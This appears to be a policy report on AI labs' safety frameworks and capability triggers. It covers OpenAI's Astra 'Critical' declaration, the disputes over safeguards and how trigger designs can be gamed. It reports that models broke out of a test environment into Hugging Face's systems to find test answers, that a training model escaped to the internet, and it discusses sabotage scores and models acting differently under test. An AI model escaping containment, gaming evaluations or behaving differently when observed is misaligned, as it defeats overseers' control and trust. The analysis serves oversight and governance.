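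OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards against misalignment before a model rated High in cybersecurity is used at large scale inside the company. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. It argued that this broke a California law requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks.

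OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only for a model with both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy, meaning it could carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The company called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the system card, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

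The wording of OpenAI's framework partly supports each side. In its table of thresholds, the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the column describing the possible harm, while the column listing the required safeguards does not mention autonomy. This favours the Midas Project, because a description of harm is not normally a condition for requiring safeguards. But the safeguards are there to prevent that harm, and elsewhere the framework accepts a model's lack of autonomous ability as one way of showing that it is safe enough.

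Even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement by showing that the model could not act alone for long. But the company would have had to prove this, whereas on its own reading the requirement did not apply unless it found that the model could act alone for long.

OpenAI would have struggled to demonstrate this. It said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in its tests, and that its internal experts agreed. But it conceded that it had no definitive way to measure the ability and relied on proxies. Its system card described the hacking results as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave the model 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research when told to, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo said gains like this could weaken safety arguments that depend on what a model is unable to do.

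OpenAI treated uncertainty inconsistently. It applied the misuse safeguards because it could not rule out High hacking ability, but it did not apply the misalignment safeguards even though it could not firmly rule out autonomy. This inconsistency is the best argument against OpenAI's position, whether or not it broke the law. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release.

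California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding or penalty seems to have become public since. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet the law in California and Europe. The new document says the Preparedness Framework may go beyond legal requirements and use different definitions of catastrophic risk. This might help OpenAI argue in a future dispute that some of its Preparedness Framework promises are voluntary.

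The question of autonomy came up again in July, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a hacking test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were.

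OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company wasn't monitoring the unreleased model because it had underestimated the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The break-in shows that the kind of safeguard in dispute was worth having, and that OpenAI's judgement of a model's abilities was a poor basis for deciding when to use that safeguard. It doesn't prove that the Midas Project was right in February, since GPT-5.3-Codex was a weaker model. OpenAI was also already monitoring some internal work, including its coding agents.

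### Astra and the Critical threshold

Some experts thought the July break-in had already taken OpenAI past its next cybersecurity threshold, Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted Calvin and Johnston as saying that the models seemed to meet this definition. Johnston added that the phrase about severity left room for dispute, because the flaws used in July might not have been serious enough.

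OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the threshold had been met. It later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it evidently had not given the unreleased model from the break-in that designation. That decision may have been correct, but OpenAI has not publicly explained it in as much detail as it explained Astra's designation. Among these episodes, this is the clearest candidate for a missed declaration.

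On the night of August 6, OpenAI staff concluded that they could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and the company published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that the assessment was preliminary and the formal classification was still to come.

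OpenAI made the full declaration on September 1. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In exercises led by experts, Astra also took over a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. These results were much more direct evidence than OpenAI had for either of its High declarations.

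### What the framework required at Critical

OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" once a model is Critical, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework also says OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. OpenAI had not published that update when it declared Astra Critical, and the framework's appendix on safeguards still described only the High standard.

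In August, OpenAI allowed development that met the new security rules to continue. On August 18, it said that some Astra training and evaluations met them, while a significant number remained paused. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI slowed development "as required" by its framework, but the framework uses the word "halt".

OpenAI has two defences. The first is that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical in August, so the requirement to halt did not apply. The framework does require additional safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, and the company introduced some. The second is that the requirement to halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards, and it could say that its new security rules specified them.

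Both readings are plausible, but together they leave the halt with little force. If a company can write its safeguards during the weeks of uncertainty, it can announce that it has met its own standard on the day of the full declaration. OpenAI did this on September 1, when it declared Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release in the same post. The delay was still useful because OpenAI used it to build protections, but outsiders had no earlier Critical standard to compare them with.

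The test results show real improvement and some remaining risk. Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful requests in tests that try to trick a model into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts of this kind, Astra would still help at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

The actual risk should be lower because OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors accounts for suspicious behaviour. In another test, based on the July break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs without production safeguards, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model that recognised the test might behave better than it would elsewhere.

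OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, at first limiting its most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. The limits had a commercial cost, because OpenAI regarded sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate work by defenders. Still, OpenAI could sell the rest of the model 27 days after its first warning.

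### Pauses for thresholds and pauses for incidents

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026, and it is easy to credit the Critical threshold with pauses that it did not cause.

| What OpenAI stopped or held back | When | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the July break-in, with work resuming case by case | Incident |
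| Some training of its latest models, including Astra | Two weeks after the break-in | Incident |
| Astra work that did not meet the stricter security rules | From August 7, with much of it still paused on August 18 | Threshold |
| Its largest planned training run | Until August 28 | Both |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days after an escape on September 20 | Incident |
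| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on November 18 | Safety standards |

In its August 18 post, OpenAI discusses the break-in and the threshold together, which makes the causes hard to separate. Its September post more clearly links the two-week pause to the break-in. OpenAI also held back its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, while it raised the requirements for the training environment in response to both the break-in and Astra's abilities.

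The broadest stop OpenAI has described followed the September escape, in which a model in training used a configuration error to get past the barriers between it and the internet. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's later account. This was closer to the halt in the framework than anything OpenAI did in response to Astra being Critical.

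OpenAI said its new security rules had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said in August that staff could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, however long that took (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

### The framework OpenAI was rewriting

OpenAI does not seem to have published its promised revision of the Preparedness Framework by November 18, when it described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It also asks for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

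These practices fill a gap in version 2, which focused on release and said little about how to protect models during research. They seem stricter than the old ones, and OpenAI says they slow its releases. But the November post says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, while version 2 has the group review a report on every covered model before release. The post may cover a larger set of decisions, including some too minor for the group to review, and a blog post does not replace the framework.

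Until OpenAI publishes the revision, outsiders cannot tell whether it will keep its promise to halt at Critical. The company has now released one model at that level, so the promise no longer describes what it does. It could make the safeguards it used for Astra a written minimum for future models, which would make the rule clearer and easier to check. It could also replace the halt with a general duty to use suitable safeguards, which would fit its recent conduct but give outsiders less to hold it to.

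### When the triggers bound

Each of the four capability triggers led the developer to act before it was certain that the threshold had been reached. Three of the four declarations came on the day of a product launch.

| First declaration | Time until release | Nearest change to the rule or its reading |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3, May 2025 | Same day | Security standard narrowed eight days earlier |
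| OpenAI, High in biology, July 2025 | Same day | Framework rewritten three months earlier |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity, February 2026 | Same day | Misalignment requirement clarified in the system card that day |
| OpenAI, possible Critical in cybersecurity, August 2026 | 27 days | Rewrite of the framework announced 11 days later |

A same-day declaration can reflect good planning. Under OpenAI's framework, staff should start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and both companies had warned that their models were getting close. But a developer that delayed its declaration until the safeguards were ready would leave the same public record.

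Astra is the best evidence that a trigger can force a developer to act before it is ready. OpenAI announced the problem within a day, paused work it wanted to do and withheld functions it wanted to sell. But this was less than a month after its models had broken into another company. OpenAI was already tightening security, and critics were asking whether it had missed the threshold, so it might have responded more slowly at another time.

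The triggers were weakest where they would have stopped a launch or taken resources from other work. Anthropic narrowed the part of its security standard that dealt with insiders, and OpenAI read its framework as not requiring misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's 20 percent computing pledge had even less force because it set no yearly amount and no date for a public accounting. OpenAI therefore never faced a deadline to deliver the computing power or admit that it had not.

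These cases probably make triggers look more effective than they are, because they leave out any threshold that a developer crossed without disclosing it. They also suggest why incidents stopped more work than thresholds did. Managers can disagree about whether a danger exists before they declare that a threshold has been reached, but once a model has broken into another company, they can argue only about how serious the break-in was, and the victim also knows about it.

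## Which trigger designs leave less room for drift

In most of these episodes, the developer made the decisive choice when it already knew roughly what it stood to lose from each option. A better trigger makes it choose earlier. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that companies have strong incentives to judge a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that a limit set in advance can prevent this. But such a limit also gives companies a reason to make their risk estimates artificially low. Other designs also make one step harder to game but increase the incentive to game another, so a developer usually needs to combine several.

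### A measurement protocol fixed in advance

Suppose the invented laboratory publishes a protocol before it trains its next model. The protocol lists the methods, the staff who will run them, the computing budget, the scoring rules and the formula for combining the results. If the survey gives a speed-up of 2.3 and the timed trial gives 1.6, managers don't have to choose between them. If the formula is the geometric mean, the combined result is √(2.3 × 1.6), or about 1.92. The protocol also stops managers from reporting only the lowest of five readings, or from looking for faults only in the high ones.

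*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) suggests that developers design tests by starting from a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that somebody could run within a year or so. For biological weapons, this might test whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making such a weapon. Developers can then design cheaper tests that any model able to pass the limit eval would also pass. Failing one of these is good evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. If a model does well even on the limit eval, no practical test can rule out the danger, and Karnofsky thinks the developer should then arguably assume a strong possibility of danger and act.

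The invented laboratory's limit eval could be a three-month trial in which two matched teams pursue the same research, one of them without AI. The drawback is that the laboratory would have to take its best tools away from good researchers. Karnofsky's trigger for AI research compares the pace of progress with that of 2022–2024, a period of rapid progress with good data. Whatever period a developer chooses, fixing it in advance keeps the baseline from shifting as research progresses.

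A developer can still game a protocol by choosing insensitive tests at the start. It can also follow a protocol faithfully after the tests have stopped being useful. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy group, warned in *Scaling AI Safely*, an early review of the frameworks, that developers with numerical thresholds might "check the boxes" instead of judging whether a model was dangerous. Anthropic stopped naming its decisive tests in advance partly because better ones kept appearing. A developer could deal with this by running the old and new tests side by side for one round before switching, although it would have to pay for both.

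Koessler et al. also suggest dividing an estimate among several people. For a biological attack, separate assessors could estimate how much a model helps with the idea, acquiring the materials, increasing their quantity, preparing the weapon and releasing it. Similarly, different people could estimate AI's effect on separate parts of a laboratory's research, so that nobody could easily adjust their answer to keep the total below 2x. But if they all know that low answers are welcome, small biases can compound. If the total is the product of four estimates and each is 5 percent too low, a true 2x becomes 2 × 0.95^4, or about 1.63x.

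The protocol also has to specify when testing starts. Koessler and colleagues consider training compute a very poor measure of risk, but it is easy to measure and forecast, so they recommend it as a first filter for which models need closer examination. A manager has less room to argue about how much computing power went into a new model than about whether the model is "significantly more capable".

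Developers have tried parts of this design. OpenAI set pass marks for its hacking tests, and before version 3.0 Anthropic's policy required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that its ASL-3 safeguards were working. Naver promised to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. But Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks contained little or no commitment to a regular schedule, and eight had almost no numerical thresholds.

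### How large a safety margin has to be

Campos and colleagues (2025), whose proposals Stelling and colleagues used as their scoring standard, want thresholds to include safety margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Karnofsky's earlier primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), describes the same idea as a buffer. The response begins when tests suggest that a dangerous ability is near, before it is clearly present.

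The size of the margin depends on the measurement error. Suppose again that a method is unbiased and that its error has a standard deviation of 0.25 on the natural-log scale. If the laboratory sets the trigger at a reading of 2x, it will miss a true 2x half the time. In a normal distribution, 5 percent of readings fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below the true value, so to miss a true 2x only 5 percent of the time, the laboratory needs

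ln(trigger) = ln(2.0) − 1.645 × 0.25 = 0.282

which puts the trigger at a reading of about 1.33x. But this trigger would also fire about 69 percent of the time at a true speed-up of 1.5x, and 13 percent of the time when AI had not sped up research at all.

The trigger also needs a margin for the time the response takes. If moving the researchers takes three months and the speed-up doubles every year, the speed-up grows by a factor of 2^0.25, or about 1.19, during the move. To finish before the speed-up reaches 2x, the laboratory has to start the move when the true speed-up is 1.68x. With the allowance for measurement error, the trigger falls to a reading of about 1.1x, so low that it would fire almost at once. With a single method this noisy, the laboratory can't keep both missed 2x speed-ups and false alarms rare and still have enough time to respond.

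Some dangers need a trigger that takes effect before a model reaches the dangerous level. In OpenAI's first framework, one sign that a model had reached the Critical level was that it could copy itself out of the company despite existing security. The Federation of American Scientists argued that safeguards would by definition be useless against such a model, and that a more robust rule would forbid training or possessing a model that came close to that level.

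A developer can cancel a margin by raising the threshold it applies to. If the laboratory redefined the dangerous speed-up as 3x and applied the same margin, its trigger would be at 3 × e^(−0.411), or about 2x. It could then advertise a cautious margin even though its trigger was no lower than before. The laboratory therefore has to justify the danger level separately, before it calculates the margin. Anthropic tried an explicit margin, the sixfold buffer, but later removed it.

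### Combining several metrics

Using several metrics can reduce both missed doublings and false alarms, but the rule for combining them matters more than their number. The table assumes five unbiased methods, each with an error of 0.25. In the last column, half the variance in the errors is common to all five.

| When the trigger fires | Fires at a true 2x | Fires at a true 1.5x | Fires at a true 2x with shared errors |
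|---|---|---|---|
| One method reads 2x | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| One method reads 1.33x | 95% | 69% | 95% |
| Any one of five reads 2x | 97% | 49% | 83% |
| Any two of five read 2x | 81% | 12% | 67% |
| Any three of five read 2x | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| All five read 2x | 3% | Under 0.01% | 17% |
| The geometric mean of five reaches 1.66x | 95% | 18% | 83% |

At a true 2x, all five methods reach the threshold only one time in 32, or 3 percent of the time. All five fall short just as rarely, so at least one reaches it 97 percent of the time, as the second column shows. A laboratory that wanted to look thorough could require all five methods to reach the threshold and almost never have to act.

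Shared errors make the five methods behave more like one. If the company's records leave out much of its AI work, every method based on them will give a low estimate. If the methods share half their error variance, the chance that at least one of the five fires at a true 2x falls from 97 to 83 percent. A trigger on the mean would have to drop from 1.66x to 1.45x to keep the chance of a miss at 5 percent, and it would then fire 57 percent of the time at a true 1.5x. Three methods that draw on different evidence are therefore better than ten that use the same logs.

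The rule for combining metrics also determines how a developer would try to game the trigger. If any one metric can fire it, the developer benefits from a short list and has a reason to find fault with whichever metric reads highest. If all the metrics must agree, adding more helps the developer, because one insensitive metric can block the trigger. Averaging is less vulnerable to a single bad metric, but a developer could still add several that barely move. To prevent this, the developer has to commit to a fixed list of metrics as well as a fixed formula.

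A rule that fires when any one metric crosses its threshold also works only if every metric is roughly unbiased. In Demirer and colleagues' study, lines of code rose far more than releases. A trigger that counted lines of code would fire long before research had doubled in speed, and the developer would then have a good reason to remove that metric and perhaps the rest of the rule.

Testing more often has much the same effect as adding metrics. When the true value is 1.5x, one method with a trigger at 2x fires on 12 percent of tests. If the laboratory tests monthly and the errors are independent, the trigger has a 55 percent chance of firing at least once in six months. A laboratory can therefore in effect raise its threshold, without changing the text, by testing half as often.

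Developers already use "and" and "or" in their thresholds, though usually to combine conditions, not measurements. Karnofsky's trigger for AI research fires if models can do all the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically by any mechanism. Anthropic added an "or" to its threshold in April 2026, when it introduced the second route, and an "and" in July, when it introduced the second rate to beat. Adding an "or" can only make a threshold easier to reach, and adding an "and" can only make it harder, so a reader can tell the direction of such a change without any data.

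### Making the trigger fire by default

Under a default rule, the trigger fires unless the developer shows that its model has not reached the threshold. Anthropic's policy worked this way through version 2.2 and led to the precautionary ASL-3 declaration in 2025. The rule makes the developer's judgment harder to game, because a developer that runs weak tests or gets ambiguous results has to act.

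The rule needs a standard of proof. The Carnegie Endowment primer concedes that probably no one will ever be able to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous ability. If developers had to rule it out with certainty, the trigger would fire immediately and stay on. If a developer instead has to show with 95 percent confidence that the true speed-up is below 2x, then with an error of 0.25 it needs a reading below about 1.33x. This is the same figure as before, but under the default rule the developer can raise that limit by measuring more precisely.

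| Standard deviation of the error (log scale) | Highest reading that keeps the trigger from firing |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.88x |
| 0.25 | 1.33x |
| 0.10 | 1.70x |

With an error of 0.50, the laboratory would have to act even if its tests showed no speed-up. A developer that wants to avoid false alarms therefore has a commercial reason to pay for better tests, whereas under an ordinary threshold it may benefit from not knowing the true speed-up.

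The developer can respond by understating its measurement error. If it claims an error of 0.10 when the true figure is 0.25, it can carry on until its reading reaches 1.70x, and it will miss a true 2x about 26 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. An outsider can check the claimed error against the spread of repeated measurements, but only if the developer publishes them. Even then, the check would not reveal errors common to every measurement.

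A default also has greater drawbacks as models approach the threshold. Mythos 5.2 would have triggered such a rule, although Anthropic's central estimate was below 2. Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer has to do once the rule is triggered.

### Responses small enough to carry out

A developer is more likely to admit that a threshold has been reached if it can tolerate the required response. Koessler and colleagues describe several responses milder than stopping work. The developer could notify its board or a regulator, which might be able to veto the next step, or it could run further detailed tests, perhaps with outside testers.

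Some other industries use two limits instead of one. In Britain's nuclear industry, the risk a plant poses to a member of the public is "unacceptable" if the yearly chance of death is above one in 10,000, and "broadly acceptable" if it is below one in a million. Between two such limits, a common rule is that operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics consider that rule vague, but it would give an AI developer some duty to act well before reaching the upper limit.

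The laboratory could likewise move 10 percent of its researchers at a lower reading and the full 30 percent at 2x. This would make a false alarm less disruptive and let managers find practical problems early. They could also practise the move, much as NVIDIA's framework provides for regular safety drills to test its emergency plans. But a laboratory could keep taking the smaller step and never take the larger one, particularly if it also controls the measurements that determine which step applies.

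Karnofsky proposes that developers adopt quick, cheap measures as soon as a risk seems at all plausible, and reserve triggers for measures that are expensive or take long preparation. For example, the laboratory shouldn't wait for a doubling before it logs what its agents do, but it could reasonably wait before moving hundreds of researchers. Karnofsky discloses in the paper that he is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a personal interest in how expensive such rules are. The proposal is still sensible, and it would stop a company from delaying easy precautions until a formal declaration.

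A developer could make sure that even a small response protects people by pairing each danger threshold with a threshold for safeguards, as Campos and colleagues propose. Once a model reaches a certain level of ability, its safeguards must reach a stated level too. The laboratory might require its safety staff to catch at least 90 percent of the flaws that testers plant in AI-written research code. It couldn't meet this requirement by changing job titles, but it could plant flaws that are easy to find. Stelling and colleagues found no developer with a measurable threshold for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get past them.

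A response can be tied to a calendar date, a single threshold or a gradual schedule. A date is the hardest to game through measurement, because nobody can dispute that 1 July has arrived, but the response may come years too early or too late, and the developer can still postpone the date. A dated commitment also needs a specific amount, which OpenAI's 20 percent computing pledge did not set for any particular year. Under a gradual schedule, a laboratory might move 3 percent of its researchers for every 0.1x of speed-up, up to 30 percent at 2x. Lowering a reading from 2.05x to 1.95x would then reduce the share moved by only 1.5 percentage points, whereas under a single threshold at 2x it would prevent the entire 30 percent move. The schedule gives managers less to gain from any one manipulation but a small incentive at every measurement, while a single threshold concentrates the incentive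 near the line. If managers always reported a speed-up of 2x as 1.6x under the schedule, the laboratory would move 18 percent of its researchers instead of 30.

### False alarms and the temptation to drop the policy

Critics of rigid triggers have a good case. A laboratory that moved a third of its researchers after a false alarm would lose months of work, and after two or three false alarms its managers would probably rewrite the rule. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause without ever carrying it out. False alarms would also weaken political support. The Carnegie Endowment primer argues that conditional promises can appeal both to people who expect dangerous AI soon and to people who doubt it will come, because the doubters expect the promises to require little more than testing. A trigger that fires 69 percent of the time at 1.5x would undermine the doubters' reason for supporting them.

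For similar reasons, Koessler and her co-authors think that limits based on estimated risk should inform decisions, not determine them, until the estimates become more reliable. They recommend that companies use such limits to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds. But if the managers who want to release a model can treat the risk estimate as one consideration among many, they keep much of the freedom that the trigger was supposed to remove. A developer can preserve more of the constraint by making the first step automatic and easy to carry out, and leaving judgement for later, more demanding steps.

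A second measurement is one such step. Suppose that after a reading of 1.33x, the laboratory only has to take five new, independent readings, and it moves researchers if the mean of those five reaches 1.66x. If the true figure were 1.5x, the laboratory would move researchers about 12 percent of the time, down from 69 percent when the first reading alone decides. If the true figure were 2x, it would move them about 90 percent of the time, down from 95. The laboratory would miss twice as many real doublings but avoid most of the false alarms. The second measurement would correct fewer mistakes if the new readings had the same errors as the first.

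False alarms also do less harm if the developer can reverse its response. Anthropic adopted and kept its ASL-3 safeguards without proof that they were necessary, which is some evidence that a company will tolerate an uncertain alarm if it can keep selling its models. A policy can include a condition for ending the response, as long as the developer has to meet it under the same measurement rules that applied to the trigger. Otherwise managers could declare that the trigger was met, then use a more favourable measurement a month later to end the response.

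### Rules for amending the trigger

All these protections fail if the developer can change the text when it becomes inconvenient. The developer could let changes that strengthen the policy take effect immediately but make changes that weaken it wait, say, 90 days after publication. Anthropic's narrower security standard, in force from May 14, 2025, would then have applied only from August 12, and the company would have had to release Claude Opus 4 under the old standard or delay the release. If Anthropic had published its July 2026 definition of the AI research threshold on July 8 with the same wait, the August risk report would have used the easier April definition.

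A second possible rule forbids weakening a threshold while a model is under assessment. In its simplest form, this rule would almost never allow a change, because a leading developer nearly always has some model under assessment. Judging each model by the wording in force when its training began is more practical. The developer could then amend the policy for later models at any time, but not for the model whose results it was about to see. Because the developer might try to call an old model a new one, the rule has to define the start of training by a recorded event, such as the first large allocation of computing power.

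No published framework seems to include either rule. Anthropic commits to publishing a new version of its framework by the day it takes effect, which informs readers but gives them no time to object.

Both rules require somebody to decide what counts as a weakening, which is hard when a revision loosens one condition and tightens another. The laboratory could publish worked cases with its policy, such as "AI doubles the usual pace, but not the fastest past pace", and state whether each meets the threshold. Any amendment that changed a case from "met" to "not met" would count as a weakening. Campos and colleagues similarly argue for stating acceptable risk explicitly, because a clear reference point makes a later retreat visible. The cases can't cover everything, and the laboratory could choose ones that its next amendment would not affect.

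A safety rule can change form without becoming much looser. American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million on the risks from debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced these with one combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the old total of 90. An AI developer that replaces a threshold could publish a similar comparison of the old and new limits.

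*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that companies carry out the conditional promises they would have made several years ago. Its imagined promise from 2020 includes a pause if AI shows behaviour that looks deceptive, and it argues that models have since met or nearly met every condition. This answers the complaint that companies raise thresholds as models improve, but whoever writes such a promise now knows which conditions have come true and can choose them accordingly. Instead of imagining past promises, companies with archived policies could report each new result under every earlier version of the threshold, even if only the current one bound them.

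A waiting period also has drawbacks. If staff discover a real defect, such as a baseline that counts the purchase of more chips as an effect of AI, the developer cannot fix it for three months. The developer might also publish a weakening amendment every quarter so that one is always ready to take effect. A rule that unused amendments expire would reduce this problem. The developer could also write a looser policy from the start, knowing that later changes would be slow.

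### A sample trigger for the invented laboratory

The following clause combines several of these designs. It sets the lower trigger at 1.45x on the assumption that half the error variance is common to all five methods.

> (1) In the first week of each quarter, the laboratory measures its research speed relative to 2023, using the five methods in Annex A. For each method, the annex fixes the staff, data, computing budget, scoring rules and treatment of extra computing power. Within 30 days the laboratory publishes all five results and their geometric mean. (2) If the mean is at least 1.45x, the laboratory moves 10 percent of its researchers and computing power, including the power that runs its AI agents, to the safety projects in Annex B within 30 days of publication. If the mean is at least 2x, it moves 30 percent. (3) If a result is missing or late, the laboratory makes the 10 percent move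 and keeps it in place until it publishes the result. (4) The laboratory may reverse a move after the mean has been below the threshold that required it for two consecutive quarters. (5) A change to this clause or its annexes takes effect 90 days after publication if it would change any past result, or any worked case in Annex C, from "met" to "not met", or reduce a required response. The wording in force at the start of a quarter governs that quarter's measurement. (6) These duties apply regardless of what other developers do.

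| True speed-up | Chance of moving at least 10% | Chance of moving 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 16% | Under 1% |
| 1.5x | 57% | 7% |
| 2.0x | 95% | 50% |
| 2.5x | Over 99% | 88% |

At a true 1.5x, the laboratory would often move a tenth of its researchers but rarely nearly a third. At a true 2x, it would almost certainly move some researchers, but it would have only an even chance of moving nearly a third in any one quarter.

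The clause takes effect slowly. If the research speed-up passes 1.45x just after a measurement, the laboratory could take five months to measure again, publish the result and move its staff. If the speed-up doubles every year, it would reach about 1.94x by then. The delay would use up almost all of the margin, leaving little to cover a measurement that was too low.

Managers could also shrink the safety staff before the move. Suppose the laboratory has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them in safety. If it transfers 60 of those to product work the quarter before, then moves 100 people into safety, it ends with 140 in safety instead of 200 and still complies with the clause. Measuring the increase against the highest safety staffing of the previous year would prevent this. It would be harder to stop managers from sending the least experienced researchers, or from listing projects in Annex B that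 mainly improve products.

The five methods could share a larger error than the clause allows for, particularly if the laboratory's own models rate the work. Staff could also change what they log before a measurement, which would alter the results without breaking any rule in Annex A. The laboratory could abandon the trigger by publishing an amendment and waiting 90 days, so the clause can delay and expose a retreat but not forbid it. The laboratory's own employees would still run every measurement, using records that only the laboratory can see, so the clause depends on outside audits to detect false results and penalties to discourage them.

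## Which outside checks work, and what the law now requires

An outside audit is useful only if the auditor reports what it finds, and some of the best evidence on when auditors do so comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as companies usually do for their financial accounts. An auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. Despite these rules, audits often sold for less than the measurements cost, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

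### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the state's pollution regulator and covering 473 plants in two industrial regions. For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the real cost of the work. Independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

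Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, and many of these were just below it. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. An accurate report was riskiest for those plants, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

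Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and an auditor who expected checks would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose their auditors.

### Banks that rated their own borrowers

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. From 2007, international rules known as Basel II let them use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed. Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it for this purpose, and the bank had to validate it every year afterwards.

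Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied 1,603 German banks, 45 of which adopted the new model-based approach. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates affected its capital requirement for some loans but not for others. The researchers could therefore compare two banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year, when only one of the banks could lower its capital requirement by giving a low estimate.

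The estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they affected capital requirements. For a typical borrower, this reduced the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. Losses on these loans were similar or higher, and so were the interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew how risky the borrowers were. If the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent.

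The underestimates were larger at banks that were short of capital and under the version of the rules that gave banks more discretion. Banks didn't lower their existing estimates when a loan moved to the new system, but the problem was worse in loans issued after the reform. Behn and colleagues don't allege fraud, and they compare the result to Goodhart's law. Other explanations are possible because banks were not assigned to the new system at random. But differences between borrowers are unlikely to explain the gap, because the study compares estimates for the same firm.

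### What carries over to AI

The bank study is the closer parallel to a self-assessed trigger because in both cases a company designs the measurement and saves money when the result is low. The banks' estimates were too low even though supervisors had approved the models, so fixing a measurement protocol in advance probably isn't enough unless somebody also checks the results.

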